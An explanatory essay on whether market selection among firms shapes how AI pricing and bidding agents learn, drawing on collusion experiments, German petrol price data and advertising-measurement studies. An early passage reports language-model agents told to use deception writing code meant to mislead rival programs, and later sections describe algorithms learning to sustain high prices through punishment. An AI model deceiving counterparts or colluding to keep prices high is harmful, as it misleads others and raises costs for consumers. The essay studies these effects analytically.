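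A learning disposition changed, but not through competition between dispositions. Only one page of advice existed at any time, both sellers always used it, and the model that rewrote it was tasked with raising their combined profit. A single firm would have no reason to help its rival like this, but a vendor with both firms as clients might, and Tian's setup reasonably represents that vendor. Testing whether the advice would spread by selection would require giving it to only one seller and seeing whether that seller earned more than its rival, because advice that works well when both follow it could lose money against a seller who ignores it.

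### Closer to selection among learning rules

McAvoy and colleagues worked out in theory how learning rules can compete with one another. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) come close to studying such competition with language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. In their games, each player submits a program that plays on its behalf and can read the other player's program. Agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote a program, watched it play ten rounds, read the rival's program and wrote a new one, for ten programs in all.

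The researchers gave each agent one of three standing objectives: maximize its payoff, do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or use deception where it helped. The objective affected how an agent learned from what it had seen. Agents told not to exploit anyone mostly added defences against the rival's last program, and sometimes copied parts of it. Agents told to deceive made the most attempts to exploit weaknesses, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead.

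Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs from two games into the replicator equation to see which type would take over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, and a player loses two points when the other takes one of theirs. The plain payoff maximizers took over the Coin Game from every starting mix. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the winner depended on which type was common at the start.

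The researchers only calculated the effect of selection, deriving the shares from payoffs. They never removed or copied an agent, so no new variants could appear. The players in these games can also read each other's code, which competing shops can't do.

*Decomposing Financial Market Dynamics via Mechanism Analysis in an Evolutionary Multi-Agent Simulation* (Chen, 2026) simulates a market in which agents are actually replaced, but the agents are much simpler. Each of the 120 traders is a set of 16 numbers, not a language model. The numbers cover traits such as biases, risk limits and, importantly, adaptation. The traders' own orders move the price. Every 20 trading days, the best fifth by risk-adjusted return become parents, and their offspring combine the parents' numbers with small random changes. After 50 generations, Chen compared this with a breeding rule that keeps the best trader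 of each type.

Breeding from the best traders overall left little variety. In a scenario based on the 2008 crisis, the mix of four broad strategies was about as uneven as if 91% of traders used one strategy and the rest used another. Keeping the best of each type left a far more varied population, and the mix kept shifting between generations. A firm that copies only its top earner could therefore lose its slower or more cautious agents before conditions that suit them arise. Chen's results concern strategies, risk and the realism of prices, but don't show which way the adaptation number moved.

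These studies already provide the pieces for a direct test. A researcher could start with 20 pricing agents that share a model and a goal but differ in the instructions by which they revise their own strategies, as Ying and colleagues' bidders did. The agents would trade in one market, and the researcher would replace the bankrupt ones with copies of the profitable ones, rewriting only the revision instructions. A second population would go through the same process, except that the agents to copy would be chosen at random. At the end, every survivor would face the same staged price cut from an unfamiliar rival, first with a blank memory and again after a hundred periods of trading. If the agents' reactions changed by different amounts in the two populations between these tests, selection would have altered how the agents learn.

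## Do deployed agents learn on the job or only when they are retrained?

Some deployed agents change as they work. Others react the same way on their last day as on their first, and learn only when people at the firm or the vendor update them. Testing a pricing agent with a blank memory and again after a hundred periods of trading makes sense only if trading changes the agent.

### Four ways an agent can change

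An agent built on machine learning can update its weights, the numbers that determine all its responses, during use. If it did so after each sale, then after a year the firm would be running a different model from the one it installed.

A more limited agent stays mostly fixed but uses an online algorithm to update a few numbers as results arrive. For example, a kettle seller's agent might estimate that raising the price by a dollar reduces sales by four a day. If yesterday's results suggest a reduction of six, and the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, its new estimate is 4.2.

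A language-model agent can learn from notes and history. If its job is to set prices, for example, its software sends the model the system prompt and a record of recent events each time it sets one. If the record shows that a rival cut to $28 on Monday and was back at $30 by Wednesday, the agent may hold its price the next time the rival cuts. The model hasn't changed, so the agent loses what it learned if someone deletes the record.

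Finally, people can retrain the agent. They train the model further on new data or switch to a newer one, usually at intervals.

Vendors reveal little about which of these their products use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the better-documented cases, Pricecast Fuel, petrol pricing software from the Danish company a2i Systems. The software first trains on a station's historical data, then sets prices and is re-optimized using the resulting sales. That is learning during use, but the description doesn't settle whether re-optimizing changes all the weights or only a few numbers, or how often it happens. Google's phrase "adaptive learning" leaves the same questions open about its bidding software. Amazon's free repricer follows the rule the seller picked, so it needn't learn anything.

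### Frozen weights

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is much more explicit. A firm that rents Claude requests a model by its identifier, such as claude-sonnet-4-6. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each identifier refers to one fixed version, whose weights and configuration Anthropic doesn't update. An updated model gets a new identifier. A pricing agent that keeps using the same identifier therefore can't learn by changing its weights, however long it trades.

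Anthropic sometimes changes the systems around a deployed model, such as safety classifiers and the software that routes requests, and warns that this can cause minor differences in the model's behaviour. Some older models also have a shorter alias that points to the most recent dated version, so a firm using the alias could move to a different model without deciding to.

When an agent's weights are frozen, how it learns still depends partly on the firm that runs it. Suppose two shops rent the same Claude model and give it the same prompt, but one sends it the last 7 days of prices and the other sends 90. A rival cuts its price on the first of every month and raises it again on the third. The model with 90 days of history can recognize the pattern and wait. The model with 7 days never sees two cuts at once, so it treats each one as new. If the shop that sends 90 days earns more and others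 copy it, the practice of keeping long records will spread, while the model's share of the market stays the same.

The same applies to retraining. If two firms install identical agents, and one rewrites its agent's prompt after each bad result while the other changes nothing for a year, only the first firm's agent responds to experience. A researcher who tested both agents on the day of installation would find no difference. Selection therefore acts on the firm and the agent together.

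### Two algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Agents that learn on their own may be replaced before they learn anything useful. In the best-known experiment on this, from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two Q-learning algorithms sold similar but not identical products in a simulated market. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices, from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price, and could see both sellers' last prices. With 225 possible pairs of last prices and 15 choices for each pair, each algorithm had to estimate 3,375 values.

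After each period, an algorithm updated one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and the discount factor δ sets how much the algorithm values later profits. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, suppose the old estimate is 5.00, the profit is 0.34 and the best estimate for the next situation is 5.20. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 4.94) = 5.04. The other 3,374 estimates do not change. To find out what each price was worth, the algorithms also chose prices at random, almost always at first and then less and less often.

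The algorithms earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a joint monopoly would make over the Nash outcome. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. Economists only call high prices collusion when they are sustained by this kind of punishment. When the algorithms had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't punish, their extra profits were modest.

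### How long that would take in a real market

Calvano and colleagues considered an algorithm to have finished learning when its preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. This took from about 400,000 to several million periods, depending on how much the algorithms experimented, and 850,000 on average at the midpoint of the settings they tried. If each period lasts 15 minutes, 850,000 periods is about 24 years.

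*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaced Q-learning with soft actor-critic, a newer method that uses neural networks. When a price of $29.50 does well, soft actor-critic also raises its estimates for $29.40 and $29.60, while Q-learning updates only the estimate for $29.50. Two soft actor-critic algorithms could settle on high prices within about 50,000 periods.

| Algorithm | Periods | At 15 minutes each | At one hour each |
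|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, little experimentation | 400,000 | 11 years | 46 years |
| Q-learning, midpoint of the settings | 850,000 | 24 years | 97 years |
| Soft actor-critic | 50,000 | 1.4 years | 5.7 years |

Frick's result is less reliable than the table suggests, because punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. Hettich's *Algorithmic Collusion* (2021) had earlier used neural networks to speed up learning and also beat Q-learning, but Frick considers its method still too slow for commercial use.

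Frick points out that a period has to be long enough for a new price to affect sales. A shop that sells ten kettles a day makes no sale in at least 86 of the day's 96 quarter-hours. It might need a whole day to learn anything from a price, and 50,000 one-day periods would take 137 years. A petrol station on a busy road gets useful results much sooner.

Full convergence is a strict standard, and Calvano and colleagues found that the algorithms began to raise their profits long before reaching it. But in the setting they studied most closely, the chance of a random price falls only as e^(−0.000004t), where t is the number of periods. At 15 minutes a period, the agent would still choose 87% of its prices at random after a year. A firm that reviewed its agents annually would therefore keep or drop this one for reasons almost unrelated to what it would eventually learn.

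den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that the slowness is built into the algorithm. They studied a version with only two prices, Nash and monopoly, so that they could work out every possible strategy. The most robust way to sustain high prices was to charge the high price if both sellers had charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. But this strategy doesn't pay while the rival is still choosing many of its prices at random. In their main simulation, it became worthwhile only after period 12,308, when random choices had fallen to 29%. Both algorithms then had to stumble on it at about the same time, and 41% of pairs did. Another 53% ended up with strategies that weren't best responses to each other. When the researchers made the random choices die out 100 times faster, the share of pairs that settled on a punishing strategy fell from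 46% to 1%.

They also question whether the extra profits would matter to a firm. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, profits earned after period 165 add less than 0.1% to the total discounted value of the agent's profits, and the high prices arrive hundreds of thousands of periods later. This objection is correct for the model but weaker as a prediction about firms. If a period lasts 15 minutes, period 165 comes after 41 hours, and real shops care about next week's profits. A discount factor of 0.95 would suit a period of about a year.

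Giving future profits more weight doesn't solve Q-learning's problem, though. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, the share of pairs that reached a punishing strategy fell to zero as the discount factor δ approached 1. Frick's algorithm avoids the problem because it maximizes average profit per period, which requires no discount factor.

### Training before deployment

This arithmetic assumes that an agent starts learning the day the shop installs it. Calvano and colleagues think firms probably train pricing algorithms in simulation first, as the Go program AlphaGo played against itself for weeks before it faced professionals. Their algorithms needed only a few seconds of computing time per session, so a simulation could replace the 24 years.

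But an algorithm that has learned to cooperate with one rival may not cooperate with another. When the researchers paired algorithms that had finished learning with new partners and turned off random experimentation, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered, and the algorithms settled in less than a tenth of the time they had originally needed, though at a somewhat lower profit. If each period lasts 15 minutes, a tenth of the original 850,000 periods is still 2.4 years.

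Den Boer and colleagues think this shows little, because a simulation can't reveal how real customers respond to prices. They also cite Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, who found that collusion broke down when algorithms moved from the training environment to the market. A petrol station's sales records partly solve the problem of customer responses, since they show how drivers reacted to past prices. They are less useful for predicting the behaviour of a rival that has just installed new software.

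The rematching result also complicates selection, which requires successors to resemble their parents in fitness. Suppose a retailer has an agent that earns 85% of the possible extra profit against one competitor, and copies it to a branch in another town. The copy has exactly the same learning disposition but starts at about 20% because the competitor there is different. A manager who compared the two branches in the first month might conclude that the copying had failed and go back to the old software.

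### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. In a later draft of their study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for the software's effects in data from January 2016 to December 2018.

Stations don't announce that they have installed pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from abrupt changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 30% of stations did, mostly in mid-2017. Well-run stations might be more likely to install the software, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted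 it to predict whether a given station would. They did this because the head office's decision shouldn't depend on conditions at one station.

Adoption had no significant effect on a station's average margin if the station had no competitor in its postcode area. In areas with exactly two stations, average margins didn't change when only one adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, when both did. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarizes the study's final version, which uses four signs of adoption and classifies only about 20% of stations as adopters. That version still finds that margins rose by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations where all of them adopted.

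Margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the pricing software. Adopters also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise. Assad and colleagues think the software was learning that undercutting is unprofitable. They argue that if the software had just been bad at competing, margins would have been high at the start and might have fallen as it improved. The delay is evidence against that explanation.

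The German delay fits less well with algorithms that learned from scratch. Prices in this market change about once an hour, so a year contains about 8,760 periods. Frick's algorithms need nearly six times as many, and the midpoint Q-learners almost 100 times as many. Software already trained on historical data could plausibly adjust to a particular rival in a year, which would match the rematching experiment better. Frick also notes that the German delay is similar to the time human sellers took to learn to coordinate in an earlier study of petrol prices. People in Germany were still involved, at least in choosing the software, and may have been the ones who learned.

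The delay could also have come from retraining. A vendor that released a better version in 2018, or station owners who raised the minimum price after a disappointing year, would have produced the same pattern. Assad and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which algorithms the stations used or how much control over prices owners gave them. Their measure also can't detect when a station replaces its software, because a station that has adopted counts as an adopter in every later month, even if it drops the software. The data end in December 2018, so only stations that adopted by the end of 2017 could show an effect after a full year. The study is good evidence that something changed after installation, but it can't show whether the agent learned on the job or a firm improved it.

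A German law that took effect on 1 April 2026 offers another way to find out. It lets petrol stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, but cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that the law increased petrol margins by 5 to 6 cents a litre. Agents that learn on the job should have adapted gradually as sales came in under the new rule, whereas frozen agents would have changed abruptly when someone updated them. Researchers could look for these two patterns in the daily prices of individual stations if they knew which stations updated their software and when.

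### When learning weakens selection

Market selection may work less well on agents that learn on the job. In *Myopia of Selection* (2007), Daniel Levinthal and Hart Posen simulated firms that searched for better practices while the market removed poor performers. They found that adaptation within firms can weaken selection between them.

One reason is that learning closes the gap between good and bad performers. In the replicator example, the two types began with equal shares and earned a steady 12 and 10, and the better type's share passed 99% after 26 rounds. If the weaker type instead learns on the job and halves the gap each round, earning 10, then 11, then 11.5, the two soon earn almost the same. The better type's share then levels off at about 59%, so both types stay in the market.

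Learning also makes early results a poor guide to later ones. Suppose one pricing agent earns 12 a month from the start. Another experiments more, so it earns 8.5 in its first month and 0.5 more each month until it reaches 16. It overtakes the first agent in month nine. A firm that compares their monthly earnings in month six will see 11 against 12 and drop the second agent, even though it would earn more in the long run. In month twelve, the second agent earns 14 but has averaged only 11.25 over the year, so a firm will keep it if it compares the latest month and drop it if it compares yearly averages.

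An agent with frozen weights and no stored notes avoids both problems, because its earnings change only when the market does. Firms can therefore judge frozen agents more accurately, and the better ones should spread faster. But the firms would be selecting a fixed way of reacting to prices. How that reaction improves over the years would depend on the people who update the agent, and firms that copied only the agent would not copy their updating process.

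Retraining can also cut an agent's learning short. If a vendor replaces the model every six months and each new version starts without the old one's experience, the experimenting agent never reaches month nine, even if the firm is patient. An agent that keeps its experience in notes has a better chance because the firm can give them to the new model, though that model may respond to them differently, as it may to an old prompt.

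## Do firms judge agents by profit or by dashboard figures?

To keep the agent that earns more, a firm must know what each agent earned, but profit is hard to trace to one piece of software. A shop's monthly profit depends on its stock, its rivals and the weather as well as its pricing agent, and the accounts arrive weeks later. The software's dashboard shows sales or savings within minutes, so a busy manager will be tempted to judge the agent by those figures. Selection can still occur if managers do this, but it spreads the agents that are best at raising the dashboard figures.

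### How each figure can part from profit

| Figure | What it counts | How an agent can raise it without earning more |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Money from sales | Cut prices |
| Conversion rate | Share of visits or clicks that end in a purchase | Cut prices, or pay to reach people who were going to buy anyway |
| Return on advertising spend | Sales credited to ads, divided by what the ads cost | Buy only the cheapest clicks and skip dearer ones that still pay |
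| Win rate | Share of auctions or tenders won | Bid too much |
| Savings against list price | Discount from the supplier's published price | Favour suppliers that inflate their list prices |
| Deals closed | Share of negotiations that end in agreement | Accept poor terms |

Suppose a shop buys kettles for $24 each. At $30 it sells ten a day, for $300 in revenue and $60 in profit. At $28 it sells twelve, for $336 in revenue and $48 in profit. A manager who looks at revenue will keep the agent that cut the price. Similarly, a manager who looks at discounts will keep a purchasing agent that gets 20% off a list price of $120 and pays $96 over one that gets 5% off a list price of $100 and pays $95.

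Firms use dashboard figures because they usually rise and fall with profit. But selecting on one trait also changes the traits linked to it, as when charging for tokens made Pilgrim and colleagues' agents worse at arithmetic. A shop that keeps its highest-revenue agents may also be selecting for agents that cut prices after every lost sale.

### What a bidding agent tries to maximize

Bidding agents are often designed to pursue a goal other than profit. *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) studies an agent that maximizes the total value of the ads it wins over a period such as a day, within a budget and a minimum return on spending. The minimum applies to overall spending, so the agent can buy ads that lose money as long as others bring the return up to the minimum.

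For example, an advertiser keeps 40 cents of every dollar of sales before paying for ads, and tells its agent to bring in at least $2 of sales per dollar of advertising. One group of ads costs $100 and brings $500 of sales, for a profit of $100. A second group costs $200 and brings $300 of sales, for a loss of $80. The agent buys both, because together they bring $800 for $300, or $2.67 per dollar. The dashboard shows 60% more sales than the first group alone would bring and a return above the target, but profit is $20 instead of $100. A target of $4 would have stopped the agent from buying the second group. But to choose that target, the advertiser has to know how much the next dollar of advertising adds to sales, and the dashboard shows the average.

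An advertiser's return target may not even control the average return. *tROAS in Performance Max*, a study by the advertising agency AdwService, examined nearly 10,000 changes to return targets in 201 Google accounts over 15 months. Changing the target altered how many clicks the agent bought and at what price, but barely changed the actual return. An agency's analysis of its own data is weak evidence, but if it is right, an advertiser who raises the target and sees no improvement may drop an agent for ignoring an instruction that never worked as the advertiser thought.

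Google has since changed how targets work in campaigns limited by their budgets. PPC Land's *Measured says Google turns 10 CPA targets into instructions on August 17* (2026) describes a campaign with a target of $10 per sale that had been getting sales for $5. Under the change, which Google scheduled to roll out over several weeks from 17 August 2026, the agent steers towards the stated $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target. On a fixed budget of $1,000 a day, that would mean 100 sales instead of 200. Google's rationale is that campaigns can capture additional sales or sales value, but more sales at a higher cost each would need a bigger budget. The change affects how these agents bid even if no advertiser replaces one.

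Platforms also judge bidding agents by their own goals. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for comparing such agents, includes the platform's objectives in the problem an agent must solve. One objective may be to keep the platform's total revenue at or above what a baseline bidding strategy would have produced. An agent that saved every advertiser money by bidding less would fail that condition.

### Sales that would have happened anyway

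An advertising dashboard credits an ad with a sale according to rules, such as whether the buyer clicked on it first, but the buyer might have bought anyway. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, show how misleading this can be. If an ad costs half a cent to show and each extra purchase brings $30 in profit, the ad breaks even by persuading one viewer in 6,000 to buy. Suppose the people who see the ad were already one percentage point more likely to buy than those who don't. Someone who simply compared the two groups would credit that whole difference to the ad, though it is 60 times the effect the ad needs to break even.

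eBay ran large experiments to find out how much its own search advertising achieved. Some of its ads appeared on searches that included its name, such as "tablet computer ebay". When eBay paused them, most of the lost clicks came back through the ordinary search results, which cost eBay nothing. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, conclude that ads on brand searches had no measurable short-term benefit. Across paid search as a whole, the returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had suggested.

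For other searches, eBay varied its advertising by region. Lewis and Rao, discussing an earlier draft, report that these ads raised total sales by an estimated 0.44%, which implies a loss of 68% of the money spent. The 95% confidence interval extended to a 16% profit, so even an experiment costing tens of millions of dollars could not rule out that the ads paid for themselves.

A bidding agent rewarded for credited sales would probably have bought more brand searches, since people who type a shop's name into a search engine are about to visit it. An advertiser comparing two agents by credited sales would prefer the one that was better at finding existing customers.

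Dashboards can also undervalue ads. PPC Land cites research by Meta, which sells advertising, finding that the median advertiser undervalued Meta's ads by 31% when it relied on rules instead of experiments. PPC Land's *The Google channel mix secret that doubled ROAS for 25 ecommerce brands* reports that the measurement company Fospha blames crediting the last click before a sale, which in its view overvalues search ads and Google's automated Performance Max campaigns. Both companies profit from their conclusions, but they agree that the error differs between kinds of advertising. Agents that work on ads the rules overvalue will look better than agents that work on ads the rules undervalue.

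Google lets advertisers test an automated campaign against an existing one by splitting the traffic between them. A random split makes the two audiences comparable, but if the test counts credited sales, a campaign can still win by spending more of its money on people who would have bought anyway. An incrementality experiment avoids this by withholding an ad from some people at random and measuring how much less they buy.

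### What an advertising experiment can detect

Lewis and Rao collected 25 such experiments, in which large US retailers and financial firms had spent $2.8 million on ads. In the typical retail experiment, a customer spent $7 on average over the period studied, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. The ads cost 14 cents a person. With a 50% margin on sales, a campaign would have to raise average spending by 35 cents to earn a 25% return, and an increase that small is very hard to detect when purchases vary so much.

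The median confidence interval for the return was about 100 percentage points wide, so a measured return of 25% would be consistent with a true return anywhere from −25% to 75%. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a return of 50% from zero. The median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to distinguish a return of 10% from zero.

Experiments have since become cheaper. Google's *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025) reports that the company cut the minimum cost of an incrementality experiment from as much as $100,000 to $5,000, and that better statistical methods produced conclusive results up to 50% more often. But at 14 cents a person, $5,000 reaches only about 36,000 people. If the campaign truly returned 25%, a plain comparison with an equal number of people who didn't see the ads would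 detect an effect only about 15% of the time. Even if better methods raised that by half, the experiment would usually fail to detect the effect of a good campaign. Experiments may work better for a small shop or a new product, because the same ads could raise its sales by a much larger proportion. Lewis and Rao exclude such cases from their claim.

They also argue that because firms know so little about their returns on advertising, there is little "selective pressure" on how much they spend on it, and otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts. The differences could have other causes, such as different products or customers, but they are what we would expect if the wrong budget rarely hurt a firm in the market.

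### How long a fair comparison takes

Daily profit varies much less than a single customer's purchases, but it is still noisy. Suppose one pricing agent earns 2% more than another on average, and each agent's daily profit has a standard deviation of 20%. A standard test accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and aims for an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of days it needs for each agent is

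2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20% / 2%)² ≈ 1,570

The two numbers in brackets are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. So the shop would have to run both agents for 4.3 years. A less demanding shop might settle for 800 observations of each agent, but it would then miss the difference about half the time. Google recommends running Performance Max experiments for at least four to six weeks. At this noise level, a six-week test can reliably detect only differences of about 12% or more.

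Noise weakens selection, but a large population of shops can still shift toward the better agent. A shop that has to pick one of the two agents doesn't need statistical proof and may as well keep whichever is ahead. After six weeks, that will be the better agent 68% of the time. If 1,000 shops choose this way independently, about 680 will end up with the better agent, though hardly any of them could show that it is better.

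If the dashboard overstates the worse agent's performance by 5%, that agent appears to be 3% ahead, and only about 250 of the 1,000 shops choose the better one after six weeks. Longer trials make this worse. After 1,570 days, almost every shop would have strong statistical evidence that the worse agent's dashboard figure was higher, and would choose that agent.

### Why the best of many trials is partly lucky

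Firms can test many versions of an agent at once, since new prompts take little effort to write. Suppose a retailer tries 20 versions for six weeks each on similar groups of products, with daily noise of 20% as before, and the versions' true profits have a standard deviation of 2%. On average, the version with the highest measured profit will appear 6.9% more profitable than the typical one but will really be only 2.0% more profitable, because most of its measured lead comes from luck.

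If the retailer had tested 20 identical agents, the best would still have appeared 5.8% better than average. If it had seen true profits, it would have chosen a version 3.7% better, so it loses almost half of the available improvement to noise.

The part of the winner's lead that came from luck doesn't pass to its copies. When the retailer installs the winner everywhere, the 6.9% lead shrinks to about 2%. A manager who doesn't expect this may blame the copying, or conclude that rivals have learned to beat the agent, and replace it. Firms that do this every quarter will keep changing agents with little improvement.

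Requiring a statistically significant result doesn't remove the luck. Lewis and Rao consider a test on 200,000 people of a campaign that truly returns 25%. The test fails to detect any effect 74% of the time. When it does detect one, chance has inflated the estimate, because only estimates at least about 1.6 times the true effect are significant. The campaign then appears to return 97% or more.

Choosing the top performer from short trials also favours erratic agents. If ten cautious pricing agents and ten that make large price changes have the same average profit, but the second group's profits vary twice as much, one of the erratic agents will come first in about nine trials out of ten. Erratic agents will also be over-represented at the bottom, but the firm copies only the top performer. A firm that keeps choosing this way would be selecting for agents that learn to overreact, which does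 not raise its average profit.

### When a goal other than profit pays

Economists who study delegation found in the 1980s that having an agent pursue something other than profit can be a good strategy. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) analysed owners who choose how to pay their managers before the managers compete. They found that an owner who cares only about profit may do best by paying the manager partly for sales.

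An agent can take the manager's place. In the two-seller market, where the price is 14 minus total output and each unit costs 2, two agents that maximize profit each produce 4 units and earn a profit of 16. If one seller tells its agent to maximize revenue instead, that agent ignores the cost of production and produces 5.33 units. The rival's agent cuts back to 3.33, and the price falls to 5.33. The first seller then earns 17.8 and the second 11.1. If both agents maximize revenue, each produces 4.67 units and earns 12.4.

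An agent that maximizes revenue earns more profit than one that maximizes profit, whichever of the two its rival does. It earns 17.8 instead of 16 against a profit maximizer, and 12.4 instead of 11.1 against a revenue maximizer. Firms that always kept whichever agent earned more profit would therefore all end up with revenue maximizers, and each would earn 12.4 instead of the 16 they would earn if all maximized profit.

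The gain depends on the rival's agent producing less in response. If that agent were set to produce 4 units regardless, the revenue maximizer would produce 5, lowering the price to 5 and its owner's profit from 16 to 15.

The result reverses when sellers of similar but not identical goods compete on price, as they do through Amazon's repricing tool. In this example, each seller's sales are 12 units, minus 3 for every dollar of its own price, plus 2 for every dollar of its rival's, and each unit again costs $2. The table shows what the first seller earns in both markets. Only figures in the same column are comparable, because demand differs between the markets.

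| Instructions to the agents | Sellers choose quantities | Sellers choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximize profit | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| First maximizes revenue, rival maximizes profit | 17.8 | 13.9 |
| Both maximize revenue | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| First believes units cost 3, rival knows they cost 2 | 14.4 | 18.9 |
| Both believe units cost 3 | 17.1 | 21.9 |

When sellers compete on price, an agent that maximizes revenue charges less than one that maximizes profit, and the rival lowers its price in response. If the agent instead overestimates its costs, it charges more, the rival's agent raises its price too, and both owners gain. Fershtman and Judd similarly find that owners reward managers for less than the full profit on each extra sale. They also find that owners depart less from profit as a goal when costs are uncertain, and more when costs tend to move together.

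Advertisers who use bidding agents are in a similar position, because each gives a goal to software that learns how to pursue it. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) examines whether users should tell their own agents the truth. The agents minimize regret, so in the long run each does about as well as it would have done by always playing the best single action. Such an agent adapts to its rivals without trying to influence them, but its owner can influence them by giving the agent a false number.

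Their main example is another market with two sellers who choose quantities. Each unit costs 1/2 to make, and if both users report this honestly, each earns 1/36. If one reports a cost of 3/8 instead, its agent produces more, the other agent learns to produce less, and the dishonest user's profit rises by an eighth, to 1/32. The honest user's falls to 1/64. When both misreport optimally, each claims a cost of 2/5 and earns 1/50, 28% less than if both were honest. In the market where the price is 14 minus output, the best false report is a cost of zero, which makes the agent maximize revenue.

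Misreporting doesn't always hurt everyone. In games like matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, both users are tempted to misreport, but when both do it as well as they can, they earn exactly what they would have earned if both had been honest. In companion work on auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that the incentive to misreport depends on the payment rule. Economists usually recommend second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, because bidders then have no reason to misstate what an item is worth to them. But when learning agents do the bidding, users gain by misstating it to their own agents. When winners pay their own bids, users do best by telling their agents the truth.

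When an advertiser gives its agent a goal that doesn't match profit, a researcher can't tell from the goal alone whether the advertiser chose it by mistake or as a strategy. The researcher can find out by giving the same agent the goal of maximizing profit for a while, waiting long enough for rivals' agents to adjust, and comparing the profits under each goal. In the first few days, even a strategic choice would look like a mistake, because it raises profit only after rivals' agents have learned to back down.

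## Does copying the most profitable seller breed spiteful pricing?

A firm that can't tell how good its own agent is may copy whichever competitor earns the most. Alchian expected firms to deal with uncertainty in roughly this way. In a market with few sellers, the top earner may be one whose last move reduced its own profit but reduced its rivals' profits more, and copying that seller lowers profits across the market.

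### How a losing move spreads

In the earlier two-seller market, where the price is 14 minus total output and each unit costs 2, both sellers earn 16 when each produces 4. If one of them raises its output to 5, the price drops from 6 to 5, and that seller earns 15 while its rival earns 12. The move costs the seller 1 and its rival 4, which fits the definition of spite, although the seller may only be experimenting.

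Each row below shows what both sellers do next if they follow a rule called imitate-the-best, which copies whatever the highest earner did last period.

| Outputs | Price | Profits | Next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 5 | 15 and 12 | Both produce 5 and earn 10 |
| 6 and 5 | 3 | 6 and 5 | Both produce 6 and earn 0 |
| 7 and 6 | 1 | −7 and −6 | Both produce 6 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | 5 and 6 | Both produce 6 |

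In the last row, a seller cuts its output from 6 to 5 and raises its profit from 0 to 5. But its rival, still at 6, earns 6, so the seller copies it and goes back to earning nothing. Because both sellers face the same price and costs, the one that sells more earns more when the price is above cost, and the one that sells less loses less when the price is below cost. Copying the top earner therefore pushes the price to cost, whether it starts above or below.

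Vega-Redondo (1996) proved that this happens with any fixed number of identical sellers who choose quantities, tend to copy successful behaviour and occasionally experiment. The proof appeared in a journal the next year as *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*. Economists call the competitive outcome "Walrasian".

The mistakes have to be rare because the proof depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave each outcome. One mistake in the right direction moves the sellers from 4 to 5. At 6, no single mistake spreads, whatever its size, so the sellers leave only if both make a mistake in the same period. If each seller makes a mistake in one period out of 100, at least one of them does so about every 50 periods, but both do so together only about once in 10,000. The market soon climbs to 6 and spends nearly all its time there.

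### Why small populations favour spite

The standard test of evolutionary stability, which assumes a large population, favours an output of 4 in the same market. Schaffer (1988) extended the test to finite populations in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. In a finite population, a newcomer that harms its rival noticeably lowers the average it has to beat.

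The table applies this idea to the two-seller market. Sellers pair off at random, and one newcomer produces 5 while the others produce 4. With four sellers, one of the other three meets the newcomer and earns 12 while two earn 16, for an average of 14.67. The last column gives the output that no newcomer can beat once everyone has adopted it.

| Sellers in the population | Newcomer earns | Others earn on average | Stable output |
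|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 12.00 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 15 | 14.67 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 15 | 15.56 | 4.15 |
| 100 | 15 | 15.96 | 4.01 |

With two sellers, the stable output is the competitive one, but with 100 it is almost exactly the Nash output of 4. Schaffer showed more generally that spite grows as the population shrinks.

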